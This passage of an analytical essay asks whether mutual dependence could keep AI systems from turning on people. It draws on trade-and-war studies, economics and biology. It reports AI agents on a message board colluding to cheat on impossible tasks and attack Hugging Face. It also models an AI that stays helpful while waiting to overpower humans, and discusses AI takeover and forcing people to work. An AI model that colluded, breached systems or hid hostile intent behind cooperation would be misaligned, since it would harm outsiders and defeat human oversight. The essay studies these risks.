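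The agents therefore probably began the test inclined to cheat and to seek each other's help. The impossible tasks gave them a reason to do both. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents' conduct also depended heavily on the setting. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. When it later gave models the instructions and software that its customers use, their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold in a new test. OpenAI designed that test and has an interest in presenting the incident as exceptional. METR's agreement with the company excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether it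 was part of a wider pattern.

But training does not explain everything. One agent's discovery made the attack possible, and the share of agents on the board taking part then rose rapidly from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. METR thinks the group also reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Some agents may have treated messages from others as instructions, and the remark about peers doing it suggests that seeing others take part could override an agent's doubts. Training seems to explain much of what the agents were inclined to do, while the group made it easier to do on a large scale. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give the same model the same impossible tasks with and without a message board.

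If the conduct came mainly from training, developers who notice the problem in time may be able to prevent it by rewarding different behaviour. There is less reason to trust a community left to develop its own ethics, because nothing in the group reversed the effects of training.

A single incident cannot show how often groups of agents behave like this. These agents had known each other for a few days at most, pursued goals that OpenAI had assigned and were nearly all alike. Goertzel and Pitt had in mind a community whose members had received moral teaching, and others expect members with different interests. In the laboratory studies, agents told only to maximise profit, or to choose the better of two texts, had little reason to think about buyers or authors at all. These cases are good evidence that cooperation and some sense of fairness can appear among AI agents without extending to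 outsiders, but they do not show that a more varied community, with longer to develop, would treat outsiders the same way.

### What an ethical community would have done

The agents on the message board could have prevented the attack without being unusually good. They could already object to each other's plans and reach hundreds of other agents quickly, and the agent that wanted to send the email had respected an objection. In a community whose ethics covered outsiders, an agent would have vetoed the attack, the others would have stopped helping those who continued, and at least one would have tried to warn OpenAI or Hugging Face. Many of the agents were also confident that their tasks were impossible, and they could have said so and accepted a failing score. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks, so those reports would have been useful.

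An ethical pricing agent would face a harder choice because it has obligations to both the firm that uses it and the firm's customers. It could at least tell the firm that it was keeping prices high to avoid a price war, and let a person decide whether that was acceptable. The practice would then be known, and a competition authority could hold somebody responsible for it.

The agents would have lost very little by leaving Hugging Face alone. They were not competing with people for land or energy, and their survival did not depend on winning. They also do not seem to have been hostile, since METR found many attempts to get past automated checks but only rare and weak signs of wanting to deceive people. They harmed outsiders for a small gain that they could have had without the attack. People could rely on a community of agents only if it spared them even when the gain from harming them was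 real and much larger.

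## How long AI systems would need people

Even an AI system that cared nothing for people would currently need them, because it runs on chips that people make and electricity from power stations that people operate. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep running. As long as they need anywhere near that many, killing everyone would also put an end to the AI systems. Forecasts of how long this dependence will last range from under five years to forever.

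### What AI systems get from people

Much of what AI systems need from people is physical work. People mine the very pure quartz used for chips, turn it into silicon wafers, and maintain the machines that etch circuits onto them. They also build power stations and climb poles to replace cables. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate published in the magazine Asterisk in June 2026, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, discuss how much of this work machines could take over. Lee expects that machines already do most of the routine work in chip factories and that people stay on because the machines sometimes need fixing, though he admits that he doesn't know the industry well. Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain and count the people in it.

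Companies make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but these aren't very useful yet. Waymo's driverless taxis work, though Lee expects it will be years before most taxis are driverless. AI companies are also trying to automate their own research. In January 2026, Cotra guessed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that chip designers were using AI tools wherever they could.

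AI systems also depend on people for new data. Language models learned a great deal from human writing, but it contains much less about how hard to grip a glass or what a failing pump sounds like. Developers have started to train robots by having them imitate people and learn from trial and error. If this works well, robots could gather much of this data themselves.

AI systems would also need people for legal permission, which better technology can't automate. Under present law, an AI system can't own the computers it runs on or hire anyone to repair them, so a person or company has to do both. Lawyers already use AI to draft contracts, but AI systems have no right to sign them. People could grant that right, as Salib and Goldstein propose, or AI systems could become powerful enough to ignore the law.

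### When AI systems could manage alone

Self-sufficient AI would have enough machinery to maintain itself and multiply without human labour. Cotra's test is to imagine that everyone died at once. The AI systems would first have to keep the power on and repair whatever broke. They could make some copies of themselves by improving their software, but eventually they would need more chips, buildings and power stations, and robots to build them. They would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and protect their equipment from dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

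AI systems would have to reach this point before they could kill everyone and survive, but they could take power sooner. Cotra thinks they could plausibly control the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Their need for human labour might therefore protect people from extinction but not from forced labour.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance that it will exist within 20 years below 10 per cent. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never exist.

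They disagree partly about robots' bodies. Lee points out that a human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels, so developers can't collect the data to train them. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as driverless cars use lidar to make up for cameras that see less well than eyes. Cotra thinks poor brains hold robots back more than poor bodies do, and she expects AI research to improve the brains quickly. Lee accepts that even robots with bad hands could do most jobs if they were cheap and reliable, perhaps after people had fitted machines with bigger knobs.

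Lee is more worried about repairs. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that carried lunches around a university campus. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still haven't spread that far, and he suspects that maintenance and thin profits are part of the reason.

Repairs would be an even bigger problem for AI systems on their own, because robots would have to fix each other. Suppose a robot breaks down after seven days of work, and making and fitting the new parts takes five days of robot labour. Robots would then spend 5/7 of their working time, or 71 per cent, on repairs. If each repair took more than seven days of labour, they could not keep themselves going at all. If a robot lasted 700 days between breakdowns and each repair still took five days, repairs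 would take less than 1 per cent of their time.

AI systems would also need a lot of robots. If factories made 10,000 this year and doubled their output every year, the total made would reach about 10 million after ten years, then pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth, ignoring any that wore out. This roughly matches Lee's view that going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years. But he doesn't think a good enough prototype exists, so in his view that period hasn't begun. Cotra's ten-year forecast would require production to grow faster, AI systems to manage with fewer robots, or some other technology to replace robots.

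Cotra takes seriously the possibility that superintelligent systems might direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks such machines could take decades to develop. If Cotra is right, slow progress in robotics would be less reassuring than it seems.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the world's chip factories if everyone in the industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault, and much of this is tacit knowledge, which they learned on the job and never wrote down.

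Cotra replies that developers could train AI systems on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because automating the work would be profitable. Cotra adds that AI systems might also become good enough at learning to start with the textbooks, do the job badly, and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that saving the wages of a few thousand workers would make automation hugely profitable. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can easily supply.

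Lee's thought experiment is a good measure of what an AI system would lose by killing everyone today. It is less useful for estimating the loss in ten years, because it removes the workers before anyone has learned from them. But chip factories also depend on many obscure trades, and Collier asks who would bother to automate them all. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do it. She compares this to language models, which learned to code, hold conversations and write essays at about the same time because developers trained them on such varied material. It is still unclear whether robots will learn many physical skills together in the same way.

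Recent evidence supports her more on research than on physical work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), a forecaster put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30 per cent, up from about 15 per cent. But doing a task in a test is different from replacing the person who does it at work. AI models have matched human experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic job tasks, yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the economic effects as muted.

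Cotra expects regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks to delay automation in the AI industry by at most a couple of years once AI is capable of it, because the industry adopts technology eagerly and could buy slower suppliers. She may be right about chip design, but mines and power grids have other customers, owners and regulators.

### How many people would be enough

AI systems could become much less dependent on people without becoming self-sufficient. Cotra imagines a thousand unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces so that an AI system could tell them what to do. Lee thinks AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, but that it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions. A mine in Chile, for example, would still need somebody on site even if robots did 99 per cent of the work.

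The number of people AI systems need matters because an AI system might be able to coerce or recruit a few thousand people, while controlling tens of millions would be much harder. Automation could also reduce this number more slowly than expected if the industry grows. For example, if AI systems now needed 30 million people and machines took over 99 per cent of the work, 300,000 would be enough. If the industry then grew a hundredfold, it would need 30 million again. Lee expects companies to follow roughly this path, automating 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hiring people for the rest, and expanding. Those workers could halt production by stopping work together, though any one would be easy to replace if the job was easy to learn.

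In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra describes three stages in machines' ability to work without people. Machines reach "adequacy" in an industry when they could produce something, however little, with no people. They reach "parity" when removing the machines would do more damage than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner now only slows a computer down. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The production of chips, power and everything else that AI runs on would follow as robots spread.

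At adequacy, AI systems would be able to survive without people but would still lose almost everything by killing them. How well this protects people depends on how patient the systems are. Suppose that losing people would cut AI output to 1 per cent of its former level, and that output could then double every year. It would recover in under seven years. A system that planned for centuries might accept that temporary loss, so the inequality for peace depends on how fast AI systems could grow alone as well as how much they could produce at first.

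Cotra and Lee agree on much of the evidence that would settle their dispute. Both want to see how fast humanoid robots improve and how many of them companies are making. Lee would also watch their cost and how easily they can be repaired, and he says a rapid rise in their number would suggest he was wrong, even if they weren't very good. Cotra would move her forecast for robots later if general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next few years. They disagree about what the use of specialised machines would mean. Cotra would count any automation of chip or power production as progress toward self-sufficiency. Lee thinks that if companies keep choosing machines that are bolted to the floor and need a person to carry the parts, people will remain essential.

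### Whether people would still be worth paying

AI systems that could survive without people might still find it worthwhile to hire them. Economists explain this with comparative advantage, the ability to produce something at a lower cost in other goods forgone than a partner can. A party can have it even if the partner is better at everything. Suppose that AI systems and people can each spend an hour on research or on care, such as looking after computers:

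| | Research in an hour | Care in an hour | Research forgone per unit of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI system** | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| **Person** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI system is 100 times as good as a person at research and 20 times as good at care. But it gives up 5 units of research for each unit of care it provides, while a person gives up only 1. If they agree on a price of 3 units of research for each unit of care, both gain. To get 20 units of care, the AI system could spend an hour providing it and lose 100 units of research. If it hires people instead, it spends the hour on research and pays them 60 units, which leaves it 40 units better off. The people work for 20 hours and receive 60 units of research, which is 40 more than they could have produced themselves in that time.

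Both sides would benefit from any exchange rate between 1 and 5 units of research per unit of care. If the AI system became ten times better at research but no better at care, it would give up 50 units of research for each unit of care it produced itself, so it could offer people far more for theirs. If it became ten times better at both, nothing would change. If it learned to produce 100 units of care an hour, it would give up only 1 unit of research for each, and it would gain nothing by hiring anyone. Greater ability can therefore make people's work more valuable to the AI system or remove its reason to hire them, depending on which abilities improve.

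The example also assumes that the people are alive. Suppose the energy, land and materials needed to support a person for each hour of work could instead run another AI system for an hour. These resources yield 1 unit of care when used to support the person and 20 when used to run the AI system. Their owner gains more by replacing the person, even though the person still has a comparative advantage in care.

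With these numbers, a person is worth keeping only if the resources that support them for an hour could run an AI system for less than three minutes, the time it needs to produce 1 unit of care. At a price of 3, the person's hourly wage is worth only 1.8 minutes of AI time. Comparative advantage means that people earn more by trading than by working alone, but a person who had to outbid AI systems for food and energy might still not be able to live on that wage.

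### What would have to stay scarce

Salib and Goldstein accept this limit but argue that it may not apply. Their first reason is that people could remain better than AI systems at some tasks for longer than many expect. Data on those tasks might be hard to collect, robots might be clumsy at delicate work, and AI systems still fail at surprising things. AI systems trained on human writing might also prefer that people do certain jobs. Salib and Goldstein think these advantages will probably run out eventually, after which people would have to rely on comparative advantage.

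To explain how that could work, they imagine an AI system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It can do everything better than people, but any chip it uses to control a maintenance robot can't be used to find primes. It might therefore hire people to look after its servers in exchange for something that takes it little computing to produce, such as the formula for a vaccine. It would never run out of primes to find, so its chips would always have a better use than controlling robots.

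Whether trade between people and an AI system lasts depends on which resource the system is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, so a system short of chips loses little by supporting them. But because people need energy, a system short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark", as Salib and Goldstein put it. They therefore argue that trade will last only if the system is short of something that human labour hardly uses and always has a valuable use for more of it.

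They are fairly optimistic about the first condition, because a powerful AI system that was short of energy might build fusion reactors and then be short only of chips. But factories can make more chips, and chips are scarce now partly because making them takes so much human skill. AI systems that could build and run the factories themselves would keep making chips until they ran short of something else, perhaps energy, land or materials that people also need. Human comparative advantage might last through a long chip shortage, but it is harder to see why it would last once AI systems can produce their own chips.

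*We Don't Trade With Ants* (Grace, 2023) offers a different reason for hope. Grace points out that nobody can take an ant's labour by force, although people often assume that the strong take what they want from the weak. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, so if the ants accepted sugar, people could hire them for about $5 a day, perhaps to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. She cites around $35 an hour for human cleaners. Both sides would benefit even if we could only persuade the ants to leave our kitchens in exchange for a plate of honey.

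Grace's ant example is a good answer to the idea that greater power always makes trade pointless. But ants are attractive workers partly because they cost so little to feed and can go where we can't. A person costs far more to support, and AI systems could design robots to fit almost any space. Grace concedes that people may at some point be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us. She doesn't think this has to happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, and expects people might keep some specialised uses for a while.

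### Institutions that no longer need most people

AI systems could still need some people long after the economy stopped needing most people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this would be dangerous even if no AI system attacked anyone or disobeyed its instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues ask why institutions serve people at all. Part of the answer is that people can vote and choose what to buy. But governments also need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and they need most people to obey the law without constant force. These needs gave governments reasons to educate people and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people may protect them more than voting does, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society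 without it.

Their main evidence comes from rentier states, which get much of their income from sources such as oil. A government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them, and can use oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. Norway is an exception. It remained a democracy after finding oil in 1969, but it already had strong democratic institutions and still needed its citizens for nearly everything except oil revenue. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a government stops needing its citizens in one way, but a government that relied on AI might stop needing them in several ways at once.

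People could lose influence this way without becoming poorer. Workers receive about 60 per cent of US income. If their earnings stayed the same while AI multiplied the country's total income by ten, their share would fall to 6 per cent. If the government taxed all income at the same rate, it could then lose all the taxes workers pay and still keep 94 per cent of its revenue.

Competition would push governments and companies to let AI make decisions. A company that insisted on human decisions might lose business to one that didn't, and a country that did so might fall behind its rivals. The state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make people dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Culture might not correct the problem either. Ideas that destroyed the communities holding them have tended to die out, but an idea that AI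 systems could spread by themselves could survive without a healthy human community.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe changes that reinforce each other but not the reactions that would slow or reverse them. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expected AI to make them powerless might organise against it long before it could.

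Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect it to get harder as AI systems take over policing and shape public opinion. Timing could reconcile much of the disagreement. Strikes and refusals to obey work because institutions need the people involved, so resistance would be most effective early, while institutions still depended on many people's work. By the time most people felt the loss, they might have little left to withhold that institutions needed. Jedlička's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect that people could reverse it late.

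### Keeping AI dependent on purpose

Governments could pass laws to preserve the need for people. Kulveit and colleagues discuss requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work. They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it.

Countries that adopted the rules could also fall behind. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. One requires human approval for important decisions and grows by 20 per cent a year, while the other lets AI systems decide and grows by 30 per cent. After nine years, the second economy is about twice as large. The two countries might be in a prisoner's dilemma. They could agree to require human approval, but it would be hard to check whether officials really study the decisions they approve,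 especially in another country.

Another weakness of legal dependence is that a law reserving jobs for people protects them only while somebody can enforce it. AI systems able to do those jobs could take them over once they had overthrown the government. A subsidy has the same problem, because it keeps a person employed without making anyone need the work. To ensure that AI systems would lose a lot by attacking, people would have to make sure that the systems lacked the robots or skills to replace them, and that acquiring these would take a long time.

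This would be hard to combine with the property rights that Salib and Goldstein favour, since a system could use its money to buy robots or pay engineers to teach it what they know. Governments could limit what AI systems may own, but they would have to watch for systems that used human partners or shell companies to get around the limits.

Chip factories might be the best place to preserve AI systems' physical dependence on people. There are few of them, they are hard to hide, and much of the knowledge needed to run them is tacit. Governments could forbid companies from training AI systems on that knowledge or running a factory without people. But Cotra expects the pressure to automate to be strongest in these factories, because AI companies want many more chips than existing factories can make. A country that relaxed the rule could attract the industry away from countries that kept it.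 Governments would have to maintain the rule for as long as they wanted its protection, because a dependence that both sides expect to end can give them a reason to fight.

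## Whether mutual dependence has kept the peace between nations and species

People who hope that mutual dependence will keep the peace between humans and AI often cite cases where it seems to have done so already. Salib and Goldstein suggest that trade may be why countries with close economic ties fight less than isolated ones, and Chakraborty borrows from ecologists' work on partnerships between species. Political scientists have tested the claim about trade against more than a century of records. Biologists have measured what stops partners from cheating in some partnerships between species and traced how others ended.

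### Countries that trade with each other

In *Causes of Peace*, the political scientists Oneal and Russett (2001) followed nearly 10,000 pairs of countries from 1885 to 1992, leaving out most of both world wars because trade records for those years are patchy. For each pair, they calculated the trade between the two countries as a share of each economy. They used the lower share because they expected the country with less to lose to be freer to use force.

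Oneal and Russett then estimated the risk of a fatal dispute, one in which at least one soldier died. For two neighbouring minor powers that traded little, the risk was 0.86 per cent a year. If they had traded more than nine-tenths of neighbours do, it would have been 0.58 per cent, or 32 per cent lower. For all military disputes, including mere threats, the reduction was 20 per cent. Democracy reduced the risk of a fatal dispute much more, by 86 per cent.

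A reduction of a third is worth having but leaves a lot of risk. If every year carried the same risk, the chance of at least one fatal dispute in 50 years would fall from about 35 per cent to about 25 per cent. Countries usually survive such disputes, but humanity might not survive even one determined attack by AI systems. Humanity would therefore need a much larger reduction than trade seems to have given neighbouring countries.

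Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. She counted each pair of countries once for every year from 1870 to 1938, which gave her 14,341 cases with 270 military disputes and 14 wars. Low or moderate dependence made disputes less likely when it was mutual, but extensive dependence made them more likely, even when the two sides were equally dependent. She found no effect on wars, though a moderate effect would have been hard to detect with only 14 of them.

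The two studies cover different periods and measure dependence differently. Barbieri measured how much of a country's trade was with a given partner, while Oneal and Russett compared that trade with the size of the country's economy. If a country has an economy of 1,000 and total trade of 4, of which 3 is with one neighbour, it depends heavily on that neighbour by Barbieri's measure, because the neighbour accounts for three-quarters of its trade. It hardly depends on the neighbour by Oneal and Russett's measure, because the trade is worth only 0.3 per cent of its economy. Oneal and Russett's measure is closer to what a country would lose by fighting. Barbieri's result is still a useful warning that partners with many dealings also have more to quarrel about.

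### Whether trade brings peace or peace brings trade

Merchants avoid places where they expect fighting, so peaceful countries would trade more even if trade did nothing to keep them peaceful. Oneal and Russett found that a fatal dispute cut trade between two countries by about a third in the following year and a quarter in the year after. To separate cause from effect, they allowed for each pair's disputes over the previous seven years and found that past trade still helped to predict disputes. But this method can't rule out the possibility that merchants see a war coming and leave early, in which case the fall in trade would come before the war without causing it.

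Other researchers doubted the whole finding. Ward, Siverson and Cao, in *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies*, argued that models of this kind were overfitted, meaning they matched the records used to build them but predicted other cases poorly. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny estimated the effects of trade on conflict and of conflict on trade together, and concluded that conflict reduces trade but trade does little to prevent conflict.

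The best recent evidence comes from air freight. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that cheaper flights helped some pairs of countries much more than others. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq travels about 14,000 kilometres, while a plane covers less than 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so planes changed little for them. Politics did not determine which pairs had roundabout sea routes, so a fall in conflict among those pairs is more likely to be an effect of trade. Doubling trade between two countries cut their risk of military conflict by roughly 30 per cent, according to *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which one of the same economists co-wrote for CSIS, a Washington think tank. The opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia, gave a similar result.

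Trade probably makes war somewhat less likely. But almost all the evidence is about countries that expected to keep needing what they bought, and none of them could manufacture a replacement for its trading partner.

### The war that trade did not prevent

Europe's great powers traded heavily with each other before 1914 and went to war anyway. Critics of the theory that trade prevents war have cited this example ever since. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, reply that the war started between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which were not close trading partners and had weaker ties to the world economy than their main allies did. Between 1871 and 1913, the closely connected countries of Western Europe settled several serious crises without fighting each other. Gartzke and Lupu found that crises regularly turned violent in the east, where economic ties were weaker.

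On this account, alliances drew the other powers into the war. Germany and Russia had promised to support their weaker partners, and each crisis gave them more reason to prove that they meant it. The decision whether to go to war therefore passed to those partners, which had less to lose from it.

This is a good defence of the claim that trade discourages war, but it is less reassuring to anyone relying on trade to keep the peace. Germany and Britain were important trading partners and still fought each other for four years. Something similar could happen between humans and AI if most AI systems needed people but a few did not. An attack by those few could lead frightened people to move against all AI systems, and the rest would then have to defend themselves. For mutual dependence to keep the peace, every member of either side that could start a war would have to depend on the other side.

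Dependence also restrains only those who recognize it. Norman Angell, who argued before the First World War that conquest was no longer profitable, later blamed European leaders for misjudging what a war would cost. An AI system might make the same mistake by overestimating how soon its robots could replace the human engineers it depends on.

### Who needs the other more

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade can give one country power over another. Both countries may gain from the trade, but the one that could more easily find another partner can threaten to stop trading. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's. Germany could therefore make demands that Bulgaria could not safely refuse. CSIS gives Europe's reliance on Russian gas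 before 2022 and China's controls on rare earth exports as recent examples of this kind of power.

This is Emerson's account of power applied to countries. It reveals a gap in statistical studies of disputes, which count a country as peaceful if nobody threatens or uses force. A country that gives in to every demand therefore looks the same as one that nobody bullies.

*Trade in the shadow of war* (Thoenig, 2024) estimates how much the weaker side concedes to avoid war. In Thoenig's model, two governments bargain over a dispute, and war would reduce consumption in both countries. He estimates that a large war in 2018 would have reduced Ukraine's consumption by 8.9 per cent and Russia's by 6.9 per cent. To avoid it, Ukraine would have had to make concessions worth, on average, 1 per cent of its consumption. That is half the difference between the two losses, and the same rule fits his other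 pairs of countries.

In the model, peace depends on how much the two sides would lose in total, and the difference between their losses determines who concedes. If humans and AI systems bargained like this and each would lose 40 per cent by fighting, neither would have to concede anything. If the AI systems' loss then fell to 10 per cent, people would have to give up 15 per cent. Peace could last long after the losses became unequal, but people would have to concede more as AI systems needed them less. This assumes that the AI systems could get more by bargaining than by taking what they wanted.

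Thoenig reports that countries are less likely to fight when they buy a lot from each other, and more likely to when they buy a lot from other countries, which can replace the supplies a war would interrupt. In his estimates, the cost to Ukraine of a major war with Russia fell from about 18 per cent of consumption in the mid-1990s to less than 9 per cent in 2018, mainly because Ukraine had found other suppliers. These estimates do not establish that the change made the 2022 invasion more likely, because the model still predicted certain peace until 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea, and the fighting itself then further weakened the two countries' economic ties. Russia's leaders may also have had motives that no trade model includes.

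In one way, the evidence from countries may understate how well mutual need could keep the peace between people and AI, because countries that fight lose each other's trade only for a time. Thoenig cites estimates that, in wars between 1870 and 1997, trade between the warring countries fell by 85 per cent and recovered within about ten years. An AI system that killed everyone would permanently lose whatever people supplied, unless it could supply that itself. But it would lose much less by forcing people to work for it.

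### When both sides expect the need to end

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that the effect of trade dependence on peace depends on how much trade leaders *expect*. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay on his book *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), presents this as a way to settle the disagreement over whether dependence brings peace or makes countries vulnerable. A country that depends on trade has a lot to lose by fighting if it expects the trade to continue, but it may fight to secure what it needs if it expects to be cut off. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the American government stopped the sales in the summer of 1941. Japan had limited reserves and attacked in December, partly to clear the way to the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

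Oneal and Russett tested an earlier version of Copeland's theory, under which falling trade should be more dangerous than steady or rising trade, and found no support for it. They compared three pairs of countries that all ended with the same high level of trade. The risk of a fatal dispute was 0.58 per cent where trade had been steady for seven years, 0.61 per cent where it had risen from nothing, and 0.55 per cent where it had fallen from twice the final level.

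This test is weaker than it looks. The pair whose trade fell had traded far more over the seven years than the pair whose trade rose, so the benefits of that trade could have hidden any harm from its decline. Past trends are also a crude measure of what leaders expect. Nobody could have predicted the oil embargo from the trend in earlier sales. Copeland's case studies are better evidence about expectations, though he had to infer leaders' beliefs from the records they left.

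Copeland's theory is worrying when applied to humans and AI because both sides can foresee that AI may stop needing people. People would then have a reason to act early, while they could still switch AI systems off or retrain them, and AI systems would have a reason to wait.

Suppose people value a future they control at 100 and one they don't at 0. If they act now, they have a 70 per cent chance of keeping control but lose the AI systems' services, which they value at 10, so acting is worth 60. If they wait until AI systems no longer need them, they keep control only if the systems choose to leave them alone. Waiting is therefore better only if people think the chance of that is above 60 per cent. If acting now were 95 per cent likely to succeed, the threshold would rise to 85 per cent. The more likely acting is to succeed, the more people have to trust AI systems before it makes sense to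 wait.

Suppose an AI system would like to be rid of people. It would have a 40 per cent chance of winning if it attacked today, a 90 per cent chance if it waited until it could manage alone, and a 30 per cent chance if people moved first. It does better to wait if it thinks the chance that people will move first is below five in six. In the meantime it has good reason to be helpful, since that makes people less likely to move.

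An AI system that planned to attack later might therefore behave for years just like one that never would. Years of peaceful trade normally build trust between countries, but with AI, people would learn much less from them than they might think. They would learn more by examining a system's reasoning or, if they could do it safely, by testing how it behaved when it believed it could win.

People may not act early even if they have reason to, because the companies that own AI systems would lose profits and everyone else would lose the systems' services. If those services became so useful that giving them up meant losing 40 instead of 10, acting would be worth only 30, and people would choose to wait even if they thought it more likely than not that the systems would turn on them. Growing dependence on AI would then prevent an early attack by people while leaving them exposed to a later attack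 by the systems.

### How species keep their partners honest

Partnerships between species have lasted far longer than any treaty, without courts and often without brains. In one well-studied example, bacteria called rhizobia live in small lumps, called nodules, on soybean roots. They convert, or "fix", nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them sugars in return. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that a bacterium could otherwise use to multiply. Because several strains usually share one plant, a strain that fixed nothing could still benefit from the nitrogen the others provided.

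In *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (2003), Toby Kiers and colleagues tested whether soybeans punish bacteria that fail to supply them with nitrogen. They replaced the air around some roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen, leaving the bacteria there almost no nitrogen to fix. All the bacteria belonged to the same normally cooperative strain, so any difference in how they fared had to come from the lack of nitrogen or the plant's response to it. They repeated the comparison between whole plants, between two halves of one plant's roots, and between single nodules. In each case, the bacteria deprived of nitrogen left about half as many offspring as those in normal air. The plants seemed to punish them by reducing the oxygen supply to their nodules.

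That penalty could quickly make cheats rare. If cheats and cooperators started out equally common and cheats left half as many offspring as cooperators in each generation, cheats would make up about 3 per cent of the bacteria after five generations. But the plant responds to whole nodules, so a cheat that shares a nodule with a cooperator may escape the penalty.

Biologists call this kind of penalty a sanction. Other species rely on partner choice, leaving a bad partner for a better one. On coral reefs, small cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, but they prefer to eat the nutritious mucus that protects the larger fish's skin. The biologist Redouan Bshary and colleagues observed that a larger fish with several cleaners in its range tends to go to a different one after a bad cleaning. A fish that lives near only one cleaner can't switch, and often chases the cheating cleaner instead.

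Both methods work only because the individual partner is replaceable. A soybean needs rhizobia to grow well in poor soil, but it can starve one nodule because it has many others. Mutual dependence between humans and AI would need the same structure, in which people and AI systems need each other in general but people can do without any particular system. If a country ran its power grid, hospitals and courts on a single AI model, it would depend on that model too much to punish it.

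A host can also lose its ability to punish. In a later experiment, Kiers and colleagues (2007) gave six soybean varieties, representing 60 years of breeding, a mixture of good and bad rhizobia. The older varieties produced more seed than the newer ones. They suggest that breeders working in fertilised fields had accidentally weakened the plants' defences, because a plant with plenty of fertiliser gains little by punishing bad bacteria. People who grow used to reliable AI might similarly stop maintaining the means to check it.

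A third way to prevent cheating is to make partners reproduce together. Aphids can't get all the amino acids they need from plant sap, so they rely on *Buchnera*, bacteria that live inside their cells and pass from mother to offspring. A *Buchnera* cell that harmed its aphid would reduce its own chance of having descendants. Joel Sachs and Thomas Wilcox (2006) tested this link in the laboratory with algae that live in jellyfish, passing some algae from parent to offspring and letting others move between unrelated jellyfish. The algae that could move came to multiply faster and spread more, and their hosts grew and reproduced less.

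AI systems and people have no such link. Developers might imitate it by copying only the systems whose users were doing well, much as people in Lo and Zhao's model restore the AI lineages that helped them. That would work only while people controlled the copying.

### How partnerships between species end

In *Pathways to mutualism breakdown* (2006), Sachs and Ellen Simms examined evolutionary family trees for species that had lost a mutualism their ancestors had. They found that partners seldom became parasites, though this might be expected to happen often if cheating benefits the cheater. More often, one partner went back to living alone.

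Later surveys mostly agree that breakdown is rare. Sachs and colleagues (2014) reconstructed the history of the Proteobacteria, a large group of bacteria, and estimated that partnerships with hosts had arisen between 34 and 39 times. They found few cases in which these bacteria had later become parasites or returned to living freely. Gijsbert Werner and colleagues (2018) found that, across all seed plants, the partnership with fungi that bring them nutrients from the soil had ended completely about 25 separate times. The loss lasted only where the plants had taken on other partners in their roots or had developed another way to get nutrients, such as trapping insects.

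These results support the view that need can hold very different partners together until one of them finds a substitute. They may make partnerships look safer than they are, because a family tree of living species would show little trace of a partnership that killed off both partners. Abandonment might also do more harm between humans and AI than it does in biology. A plant that no longer needs its fungi stops feeding them, and the fungi can usually find another plant. AI systems that no longer needed people would still share a planet with them and might want the same land and energy.

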